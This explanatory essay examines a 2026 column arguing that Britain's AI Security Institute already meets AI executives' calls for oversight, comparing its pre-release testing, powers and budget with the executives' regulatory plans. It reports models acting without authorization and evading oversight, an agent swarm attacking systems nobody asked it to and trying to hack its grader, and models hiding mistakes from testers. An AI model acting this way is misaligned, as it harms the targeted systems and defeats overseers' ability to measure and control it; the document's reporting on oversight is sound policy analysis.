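# The September 2026 argument that Britain's AI Security Institute is the watchdog AI executives want

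## The column's argument and its background

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests the most advanced artificial intelligence models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In September 2026 an opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, argued that the institute, with funding of about £240 million, was already the overseer American AI executives were asking governments to provide. The executives wanted governments to regulate risky frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Searches have not found the column's text, headline or author, so its argument appears below only in outline.

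The column followed a meeting in Scotland between King Charles III and AI industry leaders, in a month of unusual alarm about the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had resigned with a warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. According to *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed, while President Trump dismissed the idea. The day before the meeting, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed six incidents in which its models had behaved in "unexpected or concerning" ways, such as acting without authorization or evading oversight.

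### The meeting at Dumfries House

The King hosted about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers on 17 September at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, lists Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind; Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer; and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Buckingham Palace had said it also expected an Anthropic representative, and *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that attended.

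A British monarch does not make policy, and a royal official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views. According to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*, the official told Politico that the King wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". The Ditchley Foundation, an independent body that has run off-the-record transatlantic discussions for decades, organised the summit.

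His speech went much further than that billing. He called the substance and pace of AI development "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". He said AI was already helping to save lives in medicine, but that the people who make it were increasingly warning that it might develop "darker capacities". He spoke of existential dangers if the technology fell into the wrong hands, and asked whether the world did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". He said he hoped his guests would build international cooperation and consensus. He named no country or company, and Chan does not report him saying who should exercise that control.

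The executives made no public commitments. Friar called for joint work on safety, and Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, was a few years away. Huang, who had already criticised the calls for a slowdown, told the meeting that each company should develop its products safely and hold back any that were not safe enough. Because the executives had accepted an invitation from a king, and Huang, one of the most prominent among them, argued there for leaving safety to companies, the meeting is weak evidence of what AI executives want from governments. The column's case has to rest on what executives wrote and said elsewhere.

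McElroy's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, after the column appeared, the King brought technology leaders together again, this time with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They met for the launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) presents as a framework for a "human-centred approach" to AI that grew out of the September meeting and further confidential talks.

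### The AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, after the international AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, organised at Bletchley Park. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, describes it as the world's first state-backed body for evaluating the safety of advanced AI models. By November 2026 ten other countries had set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

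The UK government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, explains why the state should do this work. Developers do their own safety research, but they share no common standard of quality or consistency. It is also hard to judge whether a model could really help someone build a weapon without very sensitive knowledge, and the paper concludes that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security. It adds, importantly for the column, that governments will make effective AI policy and regulation only if they understand the technology better than they did in 2023. Under this plan, the institute would gather evidence, and any rules would come later and from elsewhere.

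On 14 February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and would partner with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that such uses carry serious risks of their own. The change does little to weaken the column's argument, since a body concerned with weapons and cyberattacks works on dangers close to those the King described at Dumfries House.

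The institute is still part of DSIT, and its website describes it as "a research organisation" within the department. The website also carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote as the institute's directors.

The institute is best known for pre-deployment testing, in which a developer gives it access to a model before releasing it. The testers act as a red team, which means they try to make the model fail or misbehave. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes them coaxing models into giving instructions for chemical and biological weapons, or into planning and carrying out cyberattacks. They report what they find to the developer, who can fix it before the public gets the model, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-5. The staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities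 and technology companies. The institute also works with Britain's security agencies on emerging threats and publishes much of its research. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that the institute shares its methods through Inspect, an open-source platform on which anyone can run the same kind of evaluation.

### Watchdogs and regulators

The column's plausibility depends largely on what kind of body the executives were asking for. A watchdog here means a body that examines an industry and reports on it, with or without legal powers. A regulator has legal powers to set or enforce rules, demand information and punish breaches.

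Suppose that testers find, a week before a launch, that a model will give a novice working instructions for growing a dangerous virus. A watchdog without legal powers can tell the developer, brief ministers and perhaps publish the finding. The developer can still launch if it thinks the danger is exaggerated or fears falling behind a competitor. A regulator with the right powers could forbid the launch until the developer had fixed the fault, and fine it for going ahead. The outcome would often be the same either way, because a company told of such a flaw has strong reasons of its own to fix it, but it could differ when the company and the testers disagree.

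AISI is a watchdog without legal powers and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it, relies on the goodwill of the companies. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning it into an independent regulator under DSIT, with authority to "regulate, oversee, and enforce safety standards" for frontier models. AISI would have to acquire both the independence and the authority, which shows how far it is from being a regulator.

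Journalists often use "watchdog" to mean a regulator, which makes the column's claim easier to accept than it should be. In July 2026 Hassabis called for a new American body with the power to screen the most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) used the word "watchdog" for this body, although its powers would make it much closer to a regulator. A reader who knows that executives want a watchdog and that Britain has one can easily conclude that Britain has the kind of body they want.

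### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the column's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The executives of the leading American AI companies want governments to oversee their riskiest systems.
2. The oversight they want is expert testing of those systems by a body outside the companies.
3. AISI is the best-resourced body that does such testing.
4. So the need that the executives describe is already met.

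On a generous reading, this point is more about expertise than law. Few governments employ people who can find out what a frontier model can do, and a new agency would need years to recruit them, win developers' trust and work out how to test models. Britain started in 2023. In May 2026 The Star described the institute's work as a blueprint for other governments, and reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled the British approach in some ways. If AI oversight is limited mainly by a shortage of technical skill, Britain has already done the hardest part, and other governments would do better to use or copy its institute than to start again.

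The idea had circulated for some months. Olson (2026) argued in *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills*, a Bloomberg column published in May, that government oversight was the one thing AI lacked and that Britain was better placed than the United States to supply it.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the three steps before it without premises that the argument leaves unstated. A body can be the best-resourced of its kind and still be inadequate to its task.

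One assumption is that developers will go on giving AISI access to their models. There was already public reason to doubt this when the column appeared. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, writing the day after the Dumfries House meeting, cited a Financial Times report from the previous week that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1, then the company's latest model. She described the institute's earlier access as a system of patronage that depended on the good grace of American companies and, officials suspected, of the US government too. One refusal does not show that the arrangement had broken down, but it does show that Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, could choose whether to give access.

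The argument also assumes that testing is enough without the power to act on the results. Sunak, who created the institute, has defended a very similar view. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he said in a late 2025 interview quoted in Olson (2025), *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*. His reason was that companies such as OpenAI were working well with the researchers in London who tested their models. This reason has merit, because companies that volunteer may share more, and sooner, than companies that share only what the law requires, and testers can change their methods faster than Parliament can amend a law. But it holds only as long as the companies cooperate, so this premise depends heavily on the one about access.

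Sunak's successors in government were less sure. On 28 September 2026 Narayan, asked about Coxon's warning, said that the risks had grown and that countries must build up their defences. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reported the minister's view that testing AI was not enough. This differs from ControlAI's complaint, because a country could give its testers every legal power and still have hospitals and banks that were easy to attack with a model built elsewhere. By late October Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a feature for the parliamentary magazine The House, was asking whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

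The column also assumes that a British body can oversee American firms. Some British commentators are confident that it can. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, calls Britain uniquely placed to lead internationally on AI, citing the 2023 summit and the institute among its credentials, though the commentary calls for a ban on superintelligence, a far more drastic measure than testing. Chan is more measured, writing that the safety debate centres on American companies and their Chinese rivals, with Britain in "a smaller but still vital role".

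The body that Hassabis proposed would be American, although he is British and heads a laboratory founded in London. In May, by Olson's account, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give US officials early access to new models for national security testing, so the executives had a government closer to home that was willing to examine their systems. Official cooperation between London and Washington was also strained. Trade disagreements had suspended the technology agreement that the two governments announced in September 2025, The Next Web reported, and the United States had been asking the G20 group of large economies not to create any mechanisms for governing AI. American companies can still choose to send their models to London. In December Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggested that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails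 against losing control of AI, and added that it would need the support of the United States and China.

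## What AI executives asked governments to do

The first two steps of the column's argument are about what AI executives want. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier AI in June or July 2026. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter at the end of July, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace on 12 September. These documents support the first step, because they show that the heads of three leading companies wanted government oversight of their riskiest systems. They support the second step only in part, because all three plans would let somebody keep a dangerous model from the public as well as test it.

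### The plans of June and July

Anthropic had mainly asked lawmakers for transparency laws, which would make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In June, Amodei called for binding rules as well in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, and that a law written then might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. He had since seen from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, that the risks were real. He compared frontier models with aircraft and used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, as his example.

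Under this plan, developers would have to submit any model built with more than a set amount of computing power to a qualified outside tester. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei wanted the law to confine that power to the four risks and to guard against political favouritism. He wrote mainly about American policy, because Anthropic is an American company, but thought most of his recommendations would suit other countries too.

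On 14 July Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises stockbrokers and is overseen by a federal agency. Industry would pay most of the new body's costs, so that it could afford first-rate engineers and the computing power for large tests. Hassabis told Axios that most of its board members should be independent, that it should answer to the US government, and that he hoped it would be running before the end of the year.

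The body would first set benchmark tests, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as a frontier model. For an initial period, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The testers, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories, would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, attempts to get round safety guardrails, and signs of deception. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. Later, they would write tests that the companies had never seen, since a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the American market, wherever it was developed. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

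The voluntary first phase of this plan closely resembles what AISI already did, and most of the dangers it lists are the same. This is the column's strongest point, because an executive who works in London was asking for something that a government team in the same city had been doing since 2023. But Hassabis meant the voluntary phase as a trial, and wrote that "formalisation could quickly follow". He also wanted the United States to go first, citing its economic and technical standing. There is a practical case for this, since a body that can shut a model out of the American market has leverage over every developer that wants American customers, while a British body with the same powers could only shut it out of Britain.

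*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared both plans with the one Altman published in the same five weeks. All three executives wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify that companies met them and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They also wanted the United States in charge and the rules confined to a small class of the most powerful models. They disagreed about how much power Washington should hold. Amodei asked for a federal agency that could stop a release outright. Altman's plan implies some compulsion, since the body he proposed could hardly restrict access to a model whose developer was free to ignore it, but how he would have applied that compulsion is less clear than in the other two plans.

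The timing of these plans helps explain why they all centre on the US government. In June, Axios reported, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any settled procedure. OpenAI then agreed to restrict its next model at launch to avoid the same treatment. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Part of what the executives wanted was predictable treatment by a government that had shown it could stop them. AISI could not provide that, however good its tests were, because a favourable AISI report would not oblige the US government to let a model go on sale.

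### The employees' letter and the September essay

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), dated 28 July, addressed the speed of the whole AI industry. Its 1,171 signatories, employees of frontier AI companies, warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. Amodei later used the letter's title for his essays.

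The letter asked for preparatory work on tools that did not yet exist, and a technical institute such as AISI could plausibly contribute to that. It did not propose a tester, compulsory access or a power to block a model. Its signatories were employees, but they included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed it by the next day. The letter can therefore reasonably count as evidence of what the companies would accept, though it commits them to very little. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

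In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet.

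His remedy had three steps:

- Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and he called on governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, he wrote, because it raised legal difficulties.
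- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they could verify that everyone was complying.

The first step would let embedded evaluators watch how a company makes a model, whereas pre-deployment testers receive the finished model, often only weeks before launch. If a flaw in training has been rewarding a model for hiding its mistakes, a tester may find nothing wrong if the model behaves well during the test, but an evaluator with access to the training process has some chance of noticing the flaw. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators he described would check whether the company kept its commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models. Their role does not include stopping a release, which his June plan left to the government.

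*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements were fairly general. According to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026), Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his old warnings about the technology, while Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its development. Hassabis backed the direction of the essay. A person can agree that AI is moving too fast without wanting evaluators in the office or a federal agency with a veto, and Musk is not known to have published a plan of his own. The column's claim about "AI executives" rested on the written proposals of three people, and Huang had argued publicly against the slowdown.

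By the time the column appeared, AI executives had publicly called for expert testing, compulsion, a veto and control over the pace of development. Their demand for testing was strong, and it was the only one of the four that Britain met. They addressed their plans mostly to Washington.

### What the companies asked for later

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord contained no legal duty, but it was the closest the September appeals came to a settlement in the United States. It shows which way the requests were moving, though it cannot count against the column's author because it was signed after the column appeared.

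In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for a stricter law than he had proposed in June. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a passage quoted by VandeHei and Allen. The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a means of pacing the frontier as a whole. He still thought it neither feasible nor desirable to stop AI development altogether. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, noted that a 14-day version was already in force inside Anthropic. The government would also gain the authority to block both training and releases.

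Blocking training is a much larger power than blocking a release. A company can use a model it never sells, for example to write code and run experiments for its successor, so a rule that applies only at launch does not cover the most worrying use. A team that examines models before release may arrive after a model has already helped to design the next one, which is why the November outline is further from AISI's ordinary work than the June plan was.

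On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should become relative to people. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, picks out the proposal's two principles. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

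The proposed measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next words, so a lower figure means better prediction. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies were meant to agree on the limits among themselves. Downes thought the whole proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, since a limit that rises whenever a company shows good enough safeguards never permanently rules out any level of ability. Much would depend on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough, which the two principles do not specify.

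That day, according to VandeHei and Allen, Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal, Burnham's call for a global pact under which humans must always control AI. In the same week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither man said much about what an overseer should be able to do, but their support for government action added to that of the three executives who had written plans.

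### How the requests compare with what AISI offers

The table lists the main functions the executives requested and shows which of the three who published proposals asked for each. It includes positions taken after September, with their dates. A dash means no such request is known.

| Function | Hassabis | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | Yes, by a new US standards body working with federal agencies (July) | Yes, by independent outsiders before release (July) | Yes, by a government agency or authorised private testers (June) |
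| Compulsory access | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the US | Implied by a body that certifies companies and restricts access (July) | Yes, for models above a computing threshold (June) |
| Evaluators inside companies | — | — | Yes, volunteered by Anthropic and to be required of others (September) |
| Power to block | Yes, once passing the tests becomes compulsory | Yes, by restricting access to dangerous models (July) | Yes, for releases (June) and for training (November) |
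| Coordination of pace | Yes, the body could coordinate a slowdown (July) | Yes, through agreed limits on capability (November) | Yes, through agreed limits (September) and a legal speed limit (November) |
| International reach | US body first, then shared standards (July); a global pact (November) | US leadership (July) | Agreement among democracies, then with authoritarian states (September) |

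AISI clearly supplies the first row. It has no legal power to supply the second or the fourth, and nobody has given it the task of setting the industry's pace. It has some international reach, since it tests American models and shares its methods abroad, but it does both by agreement. AISI also has people with the skills to serve as evaluators inside companies, and they would not need legal powers if the company were willing. However, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator was METR, a private organisation.

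Between June and November, the requests moved away from what AISI offers. The summer plans centred on testing before release, and the other powers depended on the results. In Amodei's November outline, testing and auditing were one of five elements, while others dealt with work inside the companies and how fast they could use one model to build another. OpenAI's proposal moved in the same direction, from what a particular model might do if misused to how capable any model should be.

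AISI remained at least as useful to the executives as before. A speed limit needs somebody to judge what a new model can do, and a rule about safeguards needs somebody to try to break them. Few organisations can do either. The later proposals therefore increased the demand for the institute's skills, while widening the gap between its powers and those the executives wanted an overseer to have. The increased demand gives the column some support if it is read generously, as an argument that skill is scarce, but it does not support the column's conclusion that the need was already met.

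### Whether the requests serve the companies

Several critics do not take the executives at their word, as the account above does. Their main charge is regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it governs, for example by keeping out competitors. If the critics are right, governments in Britain and elsewhere should be careful about giving the companies the watchdog they ask for.

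David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology and was formerly his chief AI adviser, has made the charge most often. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September he told the two companies to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted product liability to discipline AI companies by making them pay for harm their products did, and he opposed any system in which the government approves models in advance.

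After the November essay, he also argued, in remarks quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that Amodei's requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. If an audit cost $2 million, for example, a company that sells one family of models to millions of customers would hardly notice. A small firm that adapts a different model for each of fifty clients might have to pay that amount fifty times.

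How serious this is depends on which models the rules cover. Hassabis had already proposed exempting any model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and Amodei's June plan applied only above a threshold of computing power. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks objected to the level of a proposed threshold, 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs). He put the leading frontier models at about 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. If those figures are right, the threshold would catch models built with one per cent of the computing power used for the leading ones, and their developers could reasonably complain that they were not at the frontier. Lawmakers could address that complaint by raising the threshold and keeping the rest of the scheme.

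VandeHei and Allen attribute a different reply to AI safety advocates, which is that smaller models also carry risks, especially those that anyone can download and alter until few guardrails remain. This defends a low threshold but gives up the claim that the rules would leave small firms alone. Supporters of regulation have to compromise between the two replies, because a threshold high enough to spare every start-up will miss some dangerous models, and one low enough to catch them will impose costs on firms that have done nothing alarming.

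Amodei answered Sacks's preference for liability more directly in a passage of the November essay quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued for regulation in addition to the existing liability rules, and said that a company should not escape liability merely by complying with AI legislation. This matters for the charge of capture, since protection from lawsuits is one of the most valuable things an industry can get in exchange for accepting rules. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed that liability was vital but thought it was not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned. One reason is that a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent against the disasters that worry the executives most.

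AI companies may also have a hidden reason to want federal regulation, which is to avoid state laws. American AI companies face different rules in different states, and a single federal law that replaced them would save the companies trouble even if it were fairly strict. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were considering roughly this trade. The law would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should primarily set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Such a law would leave Anthropic facing most of the same state rules, so the suspicion fits the Senate draft better than it fits his proposal.

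Dave Karpf's objection has less to do with small competitors than with whether the industry should police itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that binds every company tends to preserve their order, which suits whoever is in front. Amodei comes close to conceding this in his September essay, which presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

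Anthropic, however, has accepted some burdens that its competitors have not. It committed itself to outside evaluators before any law required them. VandeHei and Allen report that it also pushed back its releases in the autumn and delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to halt Anthropic's own training runs, which a company that wanted only to keep rivals out would have little reason to do. These points count in its favour, but Anthropic chose the length of the delays itself, and a reputation for caution has commercial value for a company about to go public. At most, the evidence supports the view that the requests serve both the companies and the public to some degree. An interested party can still be right about a danger, so it makes sense to judge each proposal by its effects, whatever the motives behind it.

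Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries that the White House could capture an AI regulator. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work*, Gadinis (2026) noted that Amodei, Altman and Musk had each said they wanted rules and feared the regulator. He thought the fear reasonable. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, he wrote, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so a president could use an AI regulator to favour or punish particular companies. He wanted a written standard for AI instead, with independent auditors to check that each company had met it. His model was international accounting standards, which a club run by the profession began writing in 1973. American regulators refused to recognise them until the club changed, and in 2001 a reform separated the board that writes them from the industry that paid for it. The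 board's members work full time and have no ties to accounting firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

Both kinds of capture matter to the choice between AISI and the bodies the executives proposed. Hassabis's standards body would get most of its money from the industry and would at first consult the companies about the tests, where their influence would probably be strongest. Its majority-independent board and its later use of unseen tests are meant to limit that influence. The column could have pointed out that AISI has an advantage here, since British taxpayers fund it and the White House cannot dismiss its directors. But AISI is part of a government department, so ministers could put pressure on it much as Gadinis fears a president would on an American agency. Its access also depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives its testers a reason to accommodate them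 despite the public funding.

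## How much money and staff the institute has

The third step of the column's argument is that AISI is the best-resourced body testing frontier models. This is probably true among government bodies. AISI's £240 million covers four years, or about £60 million a year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American government counterpart, received about $10 million for 2026, so AISI has roughly eight times as much money a year. Comparing AISI's four-year total with CAISI's one-year figure gives a ratio of about 32, which overstates the difference.

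### The £240 million

The money comes from the June 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, DSIT received £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and adopting AI, including £240 million for AISI. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion would run from 2026–27 to 2029–30. In its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) lists the same £240 million in its research and development budget for those four years and calls it "continued investment".

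British government financial years begin in April, so less than six months of the four-year funding period had passed when the column appeared. If AISI was spending the £240 million evenly, it had used less than £30 million by then. Earlier budgets had paid for most of the tests it was known for.

AISI's actual annual spending is harder to establish. DSIT's financial review breaks down the department's £15.5 billion of spending in 2025–26 by main area, but AISI is too small to be listed separately. Totals for larger units are a poor guide because they include other projects. A supercomputer project, for example, caused DSIT's AI group to underspend its capital budget by £21.3 million, about a third of AISI's yearly funding.

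The AI Security Institute says on a web page that its funding is £66 million per financial year, but does not specify which year. This is a budget figure, not audited spending, but it is close enough to £60 million, a quarter of £240 million, to confirm that the £240 million is a four-year total. If the £66 million refers to 2025–26, the new settlement started with a cut of about 9 per cent before inflation.

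### The £360 million

In May 2026 The Star, reprinting a New York Times article, reported that AISI was backed by £360 million of government money. The article gives no source or period for this figure, which is £120 million more than the official £240 million. The newspaper may have added up money from different years, but simple addition does not produce £360 million. The government gave an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, which makes £340 million when added to the later £240 million. That total leaves out whatever AISI received between the first grant and April 2026, and a single year at £66 million would raise it to £406 million.

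If the larger figure covered the whole period from 2023 to 2030, it would average about £51 million a year over seven financial years. That is slightly less per year than the smaller figure implies.

After the column appeared, the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), dated 24 October. This makes the confusion worse, because adding it to the £240 million gives exactly £360 million. The New York Times had printed its figure five months earlier, so the match looks like a coincidence.

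The Treasury's announcement does not give a period for the new money. If it is spread over the same four years, AISI's yearly average would rise to £90 million. If it comes only in the last three, AISI would have about £100 million in each of those years. The same package includes £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million of credits for their models. Neither sum is part of AISI's budget.

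### AISI and its American counterpart

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. The actual amount may be slightly lower, because the text accompanying the budget, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, allows CAISI "up to" $10 million.

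A fair comparison takes three steps:

1. Divide the British total by the number of years it covers: £240 million over four years is £60 million a year.
2. Convert the result to dollars. In October 2026 Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate £60 million is about $80 million.
3. Divide by CAISI's budget for one year: $80 million is eight times $10 million.

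The table shows how much the answer depends on the first step. It also includes a comparison with NIST's wider AI work, explained below.

| Comparison | British figure | American figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average of the £240 million against CAISI's year | $80 million | $10 million | 8 |
| AISI's own yearly figure (£66 million) against CAISI's year | $89 million | $10 million | 9 |
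| Whole £240 million against CAISI's year (wrong) | $322 million | $10 million | 32 |
| Whole £360 million against CAISI's year (wrong) | $480 million | $10 million | 48 |
| Yearly average of the £240 million against NIST's AI research | $80 million | At least $55 million | 1.5 or less |
| Yearly average with the October addition, spread over four years, against CAISI's year | $121 million | $10 million | 12 |

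The Star puts £360 million next to the $10 million that CAISI would receive "this year", which could lead readers to make the mistake in the fourth row. The Star concludes that AISI is the better funded of the two, and this is still true by a wide margin after the correction.

The two budgets also cover different work. Besides testing, AISI studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, how chatbots influence people's opinions, and how society might cope as AI spreads into critical services. In the United States, other parts of NIST do some comparable work. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including CAISI's $10 million. AISI's budget is only about 1.5 times the $55 million. This comparison probably understates AISI's lead, because NIST's AI research includes a lot that has nothing to do with dangerous frontier models. The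 true ratio for comparable work is somewhere between 1.5 and 8, and the published budgets are not detailed enough to narrow it further.

American politicians of both parties wanted CAISI to have more money. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had sponsored a bill to give it a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, but he told a House hearing that it would need "closer to $100 million a year". AISI's September budget would be four times CAISI's at $20 million. At $100 million, CAISI's budget would be larger than AISI's, though the October money might bring AISI roughly level. Obernolte had already offered an amendment for the higher sum and withdrawn it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

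AISI knows its budget until 2030, while CAISI's depends on what Congress decides each year. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, lawmakers were still negotiating American science budgets for fiscal 2027 under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The British arrangement makes it easier to plan for hiring specialists for three years or building a test that takes a year to design.

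The evidence for comparisons with other countries is much weaker. Searches found no official yearly budgets for the EU AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models, or for the institutes in countries such as Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore. The AI Office also enforces European law, so its budget would include work that AISI does not do. The Star's description of AISI as "one of the world's largest and best-funded" efforts of its kind is therefore safer than the column's claim, which is firmly supported only in the comparison with the United States.

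### Staff and salaries

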